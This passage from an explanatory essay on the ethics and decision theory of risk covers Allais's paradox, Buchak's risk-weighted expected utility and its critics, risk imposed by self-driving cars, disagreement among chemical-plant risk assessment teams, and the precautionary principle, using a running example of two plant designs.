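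Similarly, to find *w*, the managers have to ask how many expected deaths among the neighbours they would accept rather than order the repairman in, which is the question the calculation was supposed to answer. But once they have the number, they can use it to check whether later decisions are consistent. Suppose they put *w* at 12 and release the gas. If there is another leak, and this time 20,000 neighbours would each run a 0.001 chance of death, releasing the gas would cause 20 expected deaths, while sending the repairman would count as the equivalent of 12.9. The managers would then have to send him or explain why ordering him in would be worse this time than the first.

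## Whether rationality permits more than one attitude to risk

Within expected utility theory, managers who prefer Design A can defend their choice in two ways. They can count fifty deaths as more than a hundred times as bad as one, or they can count something else about Design B, such as the neighbours' lack of consent, as a further harm. But suppose they think fifty deaths are exactly fifty times as bad as one and see no further harm in Design B. They just don't want to run even a small chance of the larger accident. Are they making a mistake?

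According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, and aversion to risk is one of four major challenges to it. The best-known example of that challenge is the pair of choices Allais devised in 1953.

### Allais's choices

Suppose you must choose between Option 1 and Option 2 before drawing one ticket from a hundred. On another occasion, you must choose between Option 3 and Option 4.

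| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | €1 million | €1 million | €1 million |
| Option 2 | €1 million | €5 million | nothing |
| Option 3 | nothing | €1 million | €1 million |
| Option 4 | nothing | €5 million | nothing |

The layout comes from *Risk and Rationality* (Briggs 2015), a review of Lara Buchak's book of the same name. Briggs calls the prizes Bad, OK and Good. Many people choose Option 1 and Option 4. A certain million seems too good to risk, but someone who will probably get nothing anyway may as well try for five million.

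No assignment of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. Let m be the utility of €1 million, on a scale where getting nothing has a utility of 0 and €5 million has a utility of 1. Someone who maximises expected utility prefers Option 1 to Option 2 only if m is greater than 0.89m + 0.10, which means that 0.11m is greater than 0.10, but prefers Option 4 to Option 3 only if 0.10 is greater than 0.11m.

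These choices violate the independence axiom and Savage's sure-thing principle. Options 1 and 2 pay the same on tickets 1–89, and so do Options 3 and 4, so those tickets should not affect either choice. On the remaining tickets, Option 1 is identical to Option 3, and Option 2 is identical to Option 4. Anyone who picks Option 1 should therefore pick Option 3.

Someone can follow this argument and still want Options 1 and 4. Defenders of the theory can call that a mistake, or they can redescribe the prizes so that getting nothing after turning down a certain million counts as worse than just getting nothing. Buchak thinks people with these preferences are reasonable even without the redescription, and that the theory is too strict.

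### Buchak's risk function

Expected utility theory has two ingredients, utilities and probabilities. Buchak adds a third, the person's attitude to risk. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, explains it with the example of someone who could take a dull but stable job, with a utility of 4, or join a start-up. The start-up may fail (probability 0.2, utility 1), do moderately well (0.5, utility 4), do very well (0.29, utility 6) or succeed amazingly (0.01, utility 7). Its expected utility is

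0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.29 × 6 + 0.01 × 7 = 4.01.

We can reach the same figure by starting from the worst outcome and adding the possible improvements. The person will get at least 1. There is a 0.8 chance of getting at least 3 more than that, a 0.3 chance of a further 2, and a 0.01 chance of a further 1:

1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01.

Buchak's proposal is that people may differ in how much weight they give to an improvement that has only a 0.8 or a 0.3 chance of happening. She replaces each probability p in the second sum with r(p), where r is the person's *risk function*. If the outcomes run from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better, the *risk-weighted expected utility* of a choice is

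u(x₁) + r(P₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The function must give 0 for an impossible improvement and 1 for a certain one, and it must never fall as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the formula is just expected utility. Other functions can reverse the choice of job:

| Risk function | Start-up | Stable job |
|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p | 4.01 | 4 |
| r(p) = p² | 3.10 | 4 |
| r(p) = √p | 4.88 | 4 |

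The person who squares the probabilities is *risk-avoidant* and takes the stable job. In general, a risk-avoidant person has a convex risk function, one whose graph curves upwards, so the less likely an improvement is, the less weight it gets relative to its probability. A person with a concave risk function, such as the square root, is *risk-inclined*.

Squaring also accounts for Allais's choices. If r(p) = p² and €1 million has between about 0.34 and 0.82 times the utility of €5 million, the formula ranks Option 1 above Option 2 and Option 4 above Option 3.

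Buchak's theory also separates caution from the value of money. She can say that the person who thinks a coin toss for €100 is worth exactly €30 values every euro equally but gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.3. In a blog post called *Buchak on risk and rationality*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew agrees with her that preferring a sure £50 to a coin toss for £100 seems rational, even for someone who values the second £50 as much as the first.

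Buchak argues that all these people are rational because utilities measure how good each outcome would be and probabilities measure how likely it is, but neither determines how to combine them into a value for the whole gamble. One way is to take the average, but someone may care more about avoiding very bad outcomes or about having a chance at very good ones. Buchak also proves a representation theorem like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but with weaker axioms. Anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms acts as if maximising risk-weighted expected utility, with one probability function and one risk function.

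That leaves much freedom, which Buchak restricts by distinguishing coherent attitudes from reasonable ones. Someone who never leaves the house because there might be a car accident is coherent, but gives the worst case too much importance. Buchak admits that nobody can draw a precise line between reasonable and unreasonable attitudes, but thinks the reasonable ones cover a wide range.

### Two kinds of caution about the plants

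We can check whether this helps the managers who want Design A by applying Buchak's formula to their kind of case, which she does not discuss. In the figures below, each death counts as −1 and an accident-free life of the plant as 0.

| Risk function | Design A | Design B | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p | −0.0010 | −0.0005 | B |
| r(p) = p² | −0.0020 | −0.0010 | B |
| r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p) | −0.032 | −0.158 | A |

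Both of the curved functions in this table are convex, so both describe cautious people, yet they rank the two designs differently. Squaring roughly doubles the weight of both accidents, because both are very unlikely, so Design B keeps its lead. The function in the bottom row gives each accident a weight equal to the square root of its probability. That weight is 32 times the probability for Design A's accident and 316 times for Design B's, which puts Design A ahead.

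The difference can't be explained by the managers in the bottom row being more cautious in general. If every euro is worth the same to them, they would pay up to €29 for the coin toss, whereas people who square the probabilities would pay only €25. So people who are more cautious about coin tosses can be less cautious about disasters. To predict which plant somebody will build, we have to know how they treat chances of about 1 in 100,000, and few people have had much practice with those.

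The function in the bottom row may also fail Buchak's test of reasonableness. It gives a one-in-a-million chance of death the weight that a 1 in 1,000 chance has in an ordinary calculation, and someone who lived by it would hardly dare to cross a road. But milder functions also favour Design A. One of them replaces the square root with the power 0.8, which gives a one-in-a-million chance the weight of about 1 in 63,000. This function seems very cautious but not absurd. If it is reasonable, two companies can agree about every probability and about how bad every death is, build different plants, and both be rational.

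### Can a bookmaker exploit cautious people?

The usual reply is that people who break the independence axiom can lose money whatever happens. Suppose a woman has r(p) = p² and thinks €5 million is twice as good as €1 million. A bookmaker offers her either Option 1, or Option 2 with an extra €10 whichever ticket she draws. She takes Option 1, which scores 0.5 against about 0.495. The bookmaker then looks at her ticket and tells her whether it is one of the first 89. If it is, she is sure of €1 million and will pay €5 to switch, since switching brings her €10. If it isn't, switching gives her a 10 in 11 chance of €5 million, which scores 0.83 against 0.5, so she again pays €5. Either way she ends up with Option 2 plus €5, when she could have had Option 2 plus €10.

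Buchak answers that only a naive person would fall for this, someone who takes whatever looks best at each step without thinking ahead. A sophisticated person foresees that she will want to switch. But the bookmaker can exploit her too, by charging €5 to keep quiet about the ticket. She will pay, because she knows that hearing about the ticket would make her switch, and she prefers to keep Option 1. She ends up with Option 1 less €5, although she could have refused to pay and still kept Option 1. According to Briggs, Buchak replies that refusing and keeping Option 1 was never really open to her, since nobody can choose a sequence of actions at once. A resolute person, who makes a plan and sticks to it, escapes both tricks.

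Briggs still counts the sophisticated person's loss against the theory, and that seems right. A safety agency that reasoned like the sophisticated person might pay to avoid seeing the results of a study. But an agency can publish its plan in advance and bind itself to it, so it may find it easier than a person to be resolute.

Simultaneous bets raise another problem. A risk-inclined man with r(p) = √p will pay €60 for a ticket that wins €100 if a coin lands heads, and the same for one that wins €100 if it lands tails. If he buys both, he spends €120 and gets back €100. Buchak answers that he would buy either ticket but not both, because once he has one, buying the other turns a gamble into a certain loss of €20.

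This answer protects the man from the bookmaker, but he can't tell what a ticket is worth until he knows what else he holds. Briggs objects that people with such attitudes lose a valuable way of simplifying their decisions. The loss would matter a good deal in risk assessment, because agencies usually consider one plant or one chemical at a time. If every death counts the same, managers who maximise expected utility can compare Designs A and B without knowing what else the company owns, whereas those who follow Buchak's formula with a curved risk function may have to take into account every other risk the company runs.

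### Pettigrew's redescription

Pettigrew tries to show that cautious people maximise expected utility after all, rather than calling them irrational. He does this by describing the outcomes more finely, as with the hospital's kidney. In *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), he argues that the true outcome of a choice includes the act that produced it, so a person may value £50 from a safe choice differently from £50 from a gamble.

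His method multiplies each utility by the weight that it gets in Buchak's theory and divides the result by the outcome's probability. Suppose that a gamble gives utilities of 3, 5 and 6 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted expected utility is 3 + 0.49 × 2 + 0.16 × 1 = 4.14. The new utilities are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, and their ordinary expected utility is 1.53 + 1.65 + 0.96, which is also 4.14. The two values always match, so expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory allows.

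In her book, Buchak objected that redescription gives the theorist too much freedom, because if each outcome belongs to only one act, almost any utilities will fit a person's choices. Pettigrew avoids this by requiring the new utilities to come from the old ones through a risk function. Buchak also objected that redescription confuses means with ends. Pettigrew replies that people already care about how an outcome comes about. Someone who must choose between shooting a prisoner and leaving the shooting to a firing squad may reasonably think the death worse if he causes it himself.

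In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak concedes that Pettigrew has solved the problem of too much freedom, but argues that his new utilities make no sense as utilities. In the example above, the best outcome gets 2.4 and the worst gets 5.1. This order changes if we subtract 3 from each of the original utilities, which doesn't affect any preference because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. The new utilities then become 0, 2.2 and 1.2, and the best outcome gets a higher number than the worst. Buchak concludes that Pettigrew's numbers are "a muddle" of two separate attitudes, how much a person values an outcome and how that person treats risk.

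The example of the plants supports her view. If we follow Pettigrew in redescribing the managers in the bottom row of the table, the fifty deaths that Design B might cause have a utility of about −15,800. A minister who read that figure in a safety report would badly misunderstand how the managers value lives.

But this dispute matters less for the company than it seems to. Pettigrew defends expected utility theory by making it compatible with the same preferences that Buchak permits, so on his view too the managers may build either plant. Defended this way, the theory no longer rules out Design A for people who think that each death is equally bad.

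Pettigrew's other argument does count against cautious valuations. He treats the value a person gives an act as an estimate of how well the act will turn out. Buchak illustrates this with two people, Eulalie, who maximises expected utility, and Rhoda, who squares the probabilities. They can bet on heads or on tails of a fair coin, and a winning bet is worth 100. Eulalie values each bet at 50 and Rhoda values each at 25. After the toss, one bet is worth 100 and the other nothing. The squared errors add up to 5,000 for Eulalie and 6,250 for Rhoda, so Rhoda's estimates are further from the truth however the coin lands.

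Buchak points out that this does not mean Rhoda will choose an act that leaves her worse off whatever happens. Only her estimates, taken together, come out worse, and that depends on squaring the errors, which penalises large errors heavily. If we added the errors without squaring them, the two women would tie at 100. Rhoda can also know that a bet pays 50 on average and still rank it below a guaranteed 40. Her ranking is a mistake only if the value of a gamble has to be an estimate of its result, which is close to what she denies.

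### Caution on behalf of other people

All this concerns people who take risks for themselves. The company's managers are choosing for the night operator and the neighbours, so even if several attitudes to risk are rational, the managers need to know which one to use.

Buchak's *Risk Principle* is that we should choose for other people as if they had the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable, unless we know their own. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and a muscle spasm and a pulled muscle are equally likely. Heat will cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice will slightly relieve a pulled muscle and do nothing for a spasm. You might reasonably choose either for yourself, but she thinks you should give him ice unless you know he would take the gamble. There is no such default if you are buying him an ice cream and don't know whether he likes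 chocolate or vanilla. Her reason for caution about risk is that we owe a stronger justification to someone whom our choice has left badly off than to someone who did well but might have done better.

She then gives this attitude to Harsanyi's impartial observer, who has an equal chance of being anyone. The observer cares more about the worse-off than the better-off, but doesn't care only about the worst-off, as the people in Rawls's original position do. With r(p) = p² and two people, the worse-off person gets three-quarters of the weight, so the observer will take a unit of welfare from that person only if the other gains more than three units.

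Buchak applied this argument to distributions whose results are certain, and Nebel worked out what it implies when they are uncertain. An observer who knows neither who she is nor what will happen should treat both kinds of ignorance alike, and consider each combination of person and event as one possible life. Her caution then makes no difference to the choice between the two plants. In the town of 1,000 people, she is half as likely to die with Design B as with Design A, and if living and dying are the only possibilities, even the most cautious person prefers the better chance of living. Buchak's argument therefore does not support managers who are especially cautious about large accidents.

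Nebel's main result is that the cautious observer can choose against everyone's preferences. Suppose that one ticket decides the prizes for both Ann and Bob. In the first arrangement, Ann gets Allais's Option 1 and Bob gets Option 4. In the second, Ann gets Option 2 and Bob gets Option 3. If both have the common preferences, both prefer the first arrangement. But each of them gets the same prize in both arrangements on tickets 1–89, and on the other eleven tickets they swap prizes. An observer who might be either of them therefore has the same chance of each prize in both arrangements, and so is indifferent. If someone adds €10 to every prize in the second arrangement, the observer will choose it, although Ann and Bob would both still prefer the first.

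The observer can also choose a policy that turns out worse whatever happens. In one of Nebel's examples, there are two equally likely cases. One policy gives Cat and Dan 32 units of welfare each in the first case, and 56 and 24 in the second. The alternative gives them 52 and 24 in both. If we give the worse-off person three-quarters of the weight, the first policy scores 32 in both cases and the alternative scores 31. But an observer who squares the probabilities and considers all four possible lives together gives the first policy 30 and the alternative 31, and so chooses the alternative.

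This is awkward for Buchak because she defends the veil of ignorance by saying that we should be able to justify a choice to each person. It is hard to see how anyone could justify to Ann and Bob an arrangement they both like less. Nebel claims only to have cast doubt on using her theory of individual choice behind the veil, not to have refuted the theory itself.

Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, disputes the assumption that the observer has an equal chance of being anyone. To use Buchak's formula, people behind the veil need to know their chance of ending up in each social class, so they must know how large each class would be under every principle of justice they consider. Weithman thinks it implausible that they could know this for some of those principles. Buchak has replied that knowing the size of each class wouldn't make anyone less impartial. Weithman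 answers that people choosing a society's most basic principles must meet more demanding ideals than impartiality, and that these ideals rule out such knowledge. The objection has much less force against smaller decisions, because a company, for example, can count the people who live near its plant. Weithman allows that Buchak's approach may suit some questions of distribution.

The Risk Principle also tells us to follow other people's attitudes to risk when we know what they are. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma asks whether we must. Suppose that one medical treatment will certainly shorten a patient's life by two years, and another has a 10% chance of shortening it by eighteen years and otherwise doesn't shorten it at all. The second treatment loses only 1.8 years on average, but a cautious patient may prefer the first. A doctor choosing for this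 patient might be free to use any rational attitude to risk, or might have to use one particular attitude or the patient's own. Philosophers' intuitions about this conflict, and what people do is no clearer. Thoma cites a review of many experiments in which people's decisions for others had little to do with their predictions of what those others would choose.

Thoma thinks the answer depends on what an attitude to risk is. If the cautious patient minds exposure to risk in itself, a doctor who takes the gamble deprives the patient of something even when it succeeds, and the usual reasons for respecting people's values apply. But for Buchak, an attitude to risk is only a way of pursuing one's ends. On that view, when the gamble succeeds the patient has lost nothing that he or she valued, and it is less clear why the doctor had to defer. Buchak's own account therefore weakens the case for half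 of her principle. Respect for autonomy may extend to how a person pursues an end, but Thoma doubts the argument for this.

### One car or the whole fleet

Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, takes up the same problem for machines that make decisions on people's behalf. In one of her cases, which is much like the choice between Designs A and B, a self-driving car is approaching a person who is stumbling at the side of the road. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Staying gives 0.003 expected deaths and changing lanes gives 0.002, so a *risk-neutral* car, one that minimises expected deaths, would change lanes. Thoma thinks that many human drivers would stay in their lane, even with time to reflect, to avoid any chance of killing two people. She considers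 that choice neither irrational nor immoral.

Now suppose a regulator has to decide how the cars will act in 100,000 such situations, with independent results. The cars will kill about 300 people if they always stay in their lanes and about 200 if they always change lanes. The chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is only about 0.7%. A regulator who required the cars to stay in their lanes would seem unreasonably cautious.

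The same thing can happen to our managers. Some preferred Design A because they weighted each accident by the square root of its probability. With the same attitude to risk, they would choose Design B if they were building 100,000 independent plants, valuing it at about −91 and Design A at about −107.

For Thoma, then, a machine's designers must decide whose choice it is making. The drivers and the regulator don't contradict one another, because they face different decisions. Cautious drivers might all gain by agreeing to a rule that prevents traffic jams, but they have no such reason to accept a common risk-neutral setting, because one car's choice doesn't alter the risks that another car faces.

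Designers usually give such machines a measure of success and have them maximise its expected value. As Thoma points out, this makes the machines risk neutral about that measure, so the designers adopt the regulator's attitude to risk without saying so. If a car acts for its owner, its designers should allow it to be cautious, perhaps with a setting for each owner's attitude to risk, and accept that more people will almost certainly die across the whole fleet. If it acts for the regulator, it should be risk neutral, and some owners will bear the results of choices they would have refused to make.

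## Deciding when the probabilities are poorly known

Thoma could stipulate that the car has a 0.3% chance of killing somebody if it stays in its lane. But the company choosing between Designs A and B has to rely on estimates, and if those are wrong, it may build the wrong plant even if it has thought carefully about utilities and attitudes to risk.

Hansson compares most real decisions to entering a jungle that may contain unknown dangers. Analysts often treat them like bets at a roulette table, where anybody can work out the odds. He calls this mistake the *tuxedo fallacy*, after the clothes suited to a casino. The mistake is to trust an expert's estimate for a new type of pump as much as the odds at roulette, not simply to write down a probability.

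### When the assessment itself may be wrong

Hansson also accuses risk analysts of inconsistency. Within an assessment, they weight every harm by its probability. But when assessments conflict and nobody knows which is correct, they often use the most plausible one and ignore the rest. Suppose a company is 90% confident in one assessment and 10% confident in another that puts the probability of an accident a hundred times as high. If the company maximised expected utility consistently, it would weight each assessment by its confidence in it, and the second would account for more than nine-tenths of the expected harm.

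The same problem arises when there is only one assessment, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show. Experts who calculate the probability of a catastrophe have really calculated how probable it is if their argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe, S for the argument's being sound, and P(X | S) for the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Then

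P(X) = P(X | S)·P(S) + P(X | not S)·P(not S).

Suppose an expert puts the probability at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we think there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. Even if it does, a catastrophe would be unlikely, so we put that chance at 1 in 1,000 too. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001001,

which is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the expert's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possible flaw.

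A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the expert's argument may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Studies of hospitals suggest that staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives may depend on them. A flaw can also lie in the underlying theory or in the model that applies the theory to the case. If the theory, the model and the calculations each have a 99% chance of being good enough, the chance that the whole argument is good enough is only about 97%.

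An estimate of one in a billion can be too low by much more than it can be too high, so allowing for a flaw in it raises the probability. With most estimates, a flaw could just as well mean that the catastrophe is less likely than the expert thought. The correction therefore hardly matters for common dangers, where it might change 10% to 10.001%.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody can look up how likely a catastrophe is if the argument is flawed. If we put that chance at one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total chance of catastrophe is only about two in a billion. The formula gives us a good reason to distrust the expert's figure, but it doesn't supply a replacement. A second argument can help. If it also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and its flaws are independent of the first argument's, the chance that both are flawed is only one in a million. But two arguments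 that rely on the same data or theory may share a flaw.

The correction can reverse the choice between the two plants. Suppose the analysis of each design has a 1% chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is, the chance of an accident is 1 in 100. Design A's expected deaths then rise from 0.001 to about 0.0011, and design B's rise from 0.0005 to about 0.0055, five times A's. With a 1% chance of a flaw, A is better whenever the chance of an accident with a flawed analysis is above about 1 in 1,000.

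This gives the managers a reason to avoid the rare, large accident even if they think fifty deaths are no more than fifty times as bad as one and aren't cautious about risk. They may find 1 in 100,000 harder to believe than 1 in 1,000. The neighbours may reason the same way. Hansson remarks that for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the greater part of the risk, and that people can be rational without thinking experts infallible.

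### Several teams, one plant

It is hard to find out how often analysts get such figures wrong. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) point out in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* that if analysts predict one accident in a million years, forty years without an accident is almost no evidence that they were right. But several teams can analyse the same plant, and if their figures differ greatly, most of them must be wrong.

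The European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised such an exercise between 1988 and 1990. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou report in *ASSURANCE* (2000) that eleven teams took part and reached very different results, but the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail. The teams analysed an ammonia store, according to a project record in CORDIS, the EU's research database. A later project called ASSURANCE ran from 1998 to 2001 and looked more closely at the causes. Seven teams from government agencies, research institutes, a university and a consultancy analysed an ammonia store with a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia and ten smaller tanks under pressure. The project kept the store's identity secret, so it may have been the same one.

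*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares the results from seven teams. One team only counted how many things would have to go wrong before each accident, so the accident frequencies come from the other six.

| What the teams estimated | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that a certain 10-inch pipe breaks | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 2,500 |
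| The same, after the teams agreed on the pipe's length and hours of use | 1 in 1.25 million | 1 in 220,000 |
| Yearly chance of a break where trucks load and unload, after similar agreement | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 480 |
| Distance at which gas from a burst pressurised tank could kill 1% of people | 570 m | 3,800 m |
| Deaths in an accident with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 2,000 |

The death tolls are high partly because the organisers invented a dense population around the plant, to make the differences easier to see.

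The estimates for the pipe differed by a factor of 20,000 at first, but much of that difference came from misunderstanding. Some teams considered 10 metres of pipe and others 900. One assumed that the pipe was in use for most of the year and another for 20 hours. After they agreed on these facts, their estimates differed by only a factor of six. Lauridsen and colleagues say that most of the remaining differences in frequency were between a factor of ten and a factor of a hundred. That somewhat understates the disagreement, because the teams' estimates for the rupture of a truck's tank still differed by a factor of about 3,000.

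For the accident at the loading point, one team identified four possible causes but found failure records for only one. It had to guess the other three, and those guesses largely determined its result. The teams also meant different things by the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank. Some assumed that the whole tank vanished instantly and released everything, others that the concrete wall around it would hold the liquid, and one that only part of the roof broke. The teams also didn't know how much ammonia evaporates, rather than dissolves, when it spills from a ship onto water. Their figures for the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%.

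Most of the spread therefore came from judgements about facts, or about what the question was. Nobody measured how much came from values, but values probably entered through what Lauridsen and colleagues call "analyst conservatism". An analyst who prefers to guess too high would rather raise a false alarm than miss a danger, which is the kind of value judgement Rudner had in mind. Lauridsen and colleagues rated sources of uncertainty from one to five stars, giving five to the definition of the accident and three to the analyst's conservatism or judgement. One team gave the highest figure in every row of the table. It may have been especially cautious, or it may have used unusual data and assumptions, but we can't tell which from the figures alone.

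Disagreement about how much risk is acceptable did not cause the spread, because that question arises only when officials compare the results with a limit. Every team that calculated the possible death tolls found the imaginary town in more danger than Dutch rules would allow. The teams that estimated frequencies also largely agreed about which accidents were the most and least likely, which helps an engineer decide what to fix first. That agreement doesn't help a planner decide how far away to keep houses, which would be either half a kilometre or nearly four kilometres depending on which team did the work.

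Rae and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from all the European exercises. They report differences of up to a factor of a million and say that differences of more than a factor of a thousand were common. They conclude that quantitative risk assessment isn't accurate enough to show that a plant meets a numerical target, though it may still help engineers find weaknesses. That seems right for rare accidents at complicated plants, but not for traffic deaths, where there are plenty of data.

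Better physical models have not removed the problem. *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* describes how twenty-one teams tested their models of escaping ammonia between 2021 and 2024 against field trials from the 1980s and 1990s. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2022) reported that some predictions fitted the measurements well, but that outliers produced an overall spread of one to two orders of magnitude in concentration. The teams had to predict only where the gas would go, not how often it would escape.

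A single team sees only its own result, so it may not realise how uncertain it should be. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the differences between the teams. Pasman and Rogers say in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?* that analysts still do not commonly report ranges. They quote a warning from Aven and Enrico Zio that precise numbers can be "a facade to cover up what are often political decisions".

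### Designs that allow for mistakes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways engineers can protect people without knowing the exact probability of an accident. The most thorough is to remove the hazard, for example by replacing a flammable material with one that doesn't burn, which prevents it from catching fire even in a way nobody foresaw. Another is to use a *safety factor*. Engineers commonly make a bridge strong enough for two or three times the greatest load they expect, and toxicologists have traditionally limited people to a hundredth of the highest dose that had no visible effect on animals. The third is to use several barriers, so that if one fails, the next still works.

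Backup safety barriers protect much less when a single event can disable them all. If a factory has three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But if the valves are in the same hall, one fire or maintenance mistake could disable them all. If the chance of such an event is 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing all three is about ten thousand times higher than the one-in-a-billion estimate. A fourth valve in the same hall would hardly change this, but moving one of the three to another building might help a great deal.

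The formula of Ord and colleagues also applies to the valves, because nearly all the danger comes from the chance that an assumption is false. But an engineer can move the valve without knowing how likely a fire is. This is why Hansson thinks safety factors and multiple barriers deal with uncertainty better than probabilistic analysis does. He still finds such analysis useful, provided engineers supplement it with other methods.

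Safety factors reduce the damage that a bad estimate can do, but engineers still need some idea of the probabilities to decide how much protection is enough. A bridge that can carry three times the expected load costs more than one that can carry twice that load, and the extra money might save more lives if it were spent on a hospital.

### Choosing without exact probabilities

Even after improving both designs as much as it can, the company may still have to choose between them. If it had no idea of the probabilities, it could follow *maximin*, the rule that Rawls's people adopt, and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It would then build Design A, whose worst outcome is one death rather than fifty.

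Under maximin, the company would also have to choose Design A if A were certain to kill one person and B had a one in a billion chance of killing two. Hardly anyone would accept that, and the company does know something about the probabilities, which maximin ignores. The result also depends on which outcomes someone has thought to list. If a freak accident could kill fifty people with Design A as well, maximin no longer favours either design.

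The company could instead give each probability a range. Suppose the engineers trust their estimate for Design A to within a factor of two, because small accidents are common enough to leave records, but their estimate for Design B only to within a factor of five. The expected deaths are then between 0.0005 and 0.002 for A and between 0.0001 and 0.0025 for B. If the company judges each plant by the top of its range, it will build A. If it uses the engineers' central estimates, it will build B. If it insists on a plant that is better whatever the true probabilities are, it can't choose, because the ranges overlap.

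Ranges reflect uncertainty better than single figures, but the company still needs a rule for making decisions with them, and the choice of rule depends partly on how cautious it wants to be. The ends of a range are also estimates, and analysts tend to make their ranges too narrow, as the earlier reliability exercise showed.

Many people behave as if they judged gambles by the bottom of a range. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described an example in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in some unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that the chance of black is less than 1/3, and the second implies that the chance of yellow is less than 1/3, but the two chances must add up to 2/3. The choices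 make sense if we use ranges. The chance of red is exactly 1/3, while the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The chance of "black or yellow" is exactly 2/3, while the chance of "red or yellow" could be as low as 1/3.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians think a rational person should give every uncertain statement a probability, so they think a range just postpones the question. For managers who want to minimise expected deaths, the dividing line is still a 1 in 50,000 chance of an accident with Design B. If they build B, they are acting as if the chance were lower, and if they build A, as if it were higher. They can refuse to name a figure, but they still have to choose, and delaying is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about the engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger*. They had no large trials to draw on, but people who manage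 risks commonly have to work with rough and disputed probabilities, and can't avoid it when doing nothing is one of the options.

The reply is correct about a single choice, but building B shows only that the managers are acting as if the chance were some figure below 1 in 50,000. If they make several choices in the way that people do in Ellsberg's case, no single assignment of probabilities will fit them all. Bayesians will say that the managers are then irrational, but that depends on whether rationality requires following Savage's axioms, which people also dispute when they discuss Allais's choices.

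Hansson's more practical answer is that nobody could live up to the Bayesian ideal, because we can't keep track of a probability for every statement. We have to treat most of what we believe as certain and question a little of it at a time. An engineer designing one part of a machine, for example, takes the other parts for granted. What we take for granted also depends on what is at stake. Someone who has just checked a revolver may say he knows it is empty, but still object if a friend points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger.

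A Bayesian can accept all this and still recommend calculating the implied probability as a check. If the managers choose A by looking at the top of each range, they are acting as if B's chance of an accident were above 1 in 50,000. They can defend that, because the engineers' range goes up to 1 in 20,000. If their rule had required them to act as if the chance were above 1 in 10, they would have a good reason to give up the rule.

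### Precaution and its own dangers

The United Nations' Rio Declaration and the European Union's treaty have both contained the precautionary principle since 1992. In this legal form, it applies when there are scientific reasons to suspect a danger to health or the environment but not enough evidence to prove it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle is that we may then act against the danger, and often should. It is therefore about how much evidence we need before acting. People often take it for a general rule of caution, rather like maximin, but it doesn't require anyone to assume the worst.

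One reason for such a principle is that some serious harms are almost impossible to prove. Hansson imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five of the 1,000 people exposed to it. The first causes a liver cancer that is otherwise very rare, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1% to 1.5%, which statisticians can detect, though nobody can tell which patients would have been healthy without it. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%, which no one can distinguish from chance. A government that waits for proof from the exposed group will never act against the third chemical, even though it harms as many people as each of the others.

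The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precaution can forbid every option, including doing nothing, because measures against one danger usually create another. A country that closes its reactors for fear of an accident may burn more coal. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market for fear of side effects leaves patients with the disease. *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses a related worry, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities of disaster matter, anybody can block almost anything by describing a big enough disaster. (The paper replies that claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny.)

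The legal principle requires scientific grounds for suspicion, so it does not apply to the invented disaster. Under the principle, we often should act but do not always have to, so officials may consider the drawbacks of their precautions. This partly answers Sunstein, whose objection is strong against a rule that forbids anything that might do harm but weaker against the principle in the treaties.

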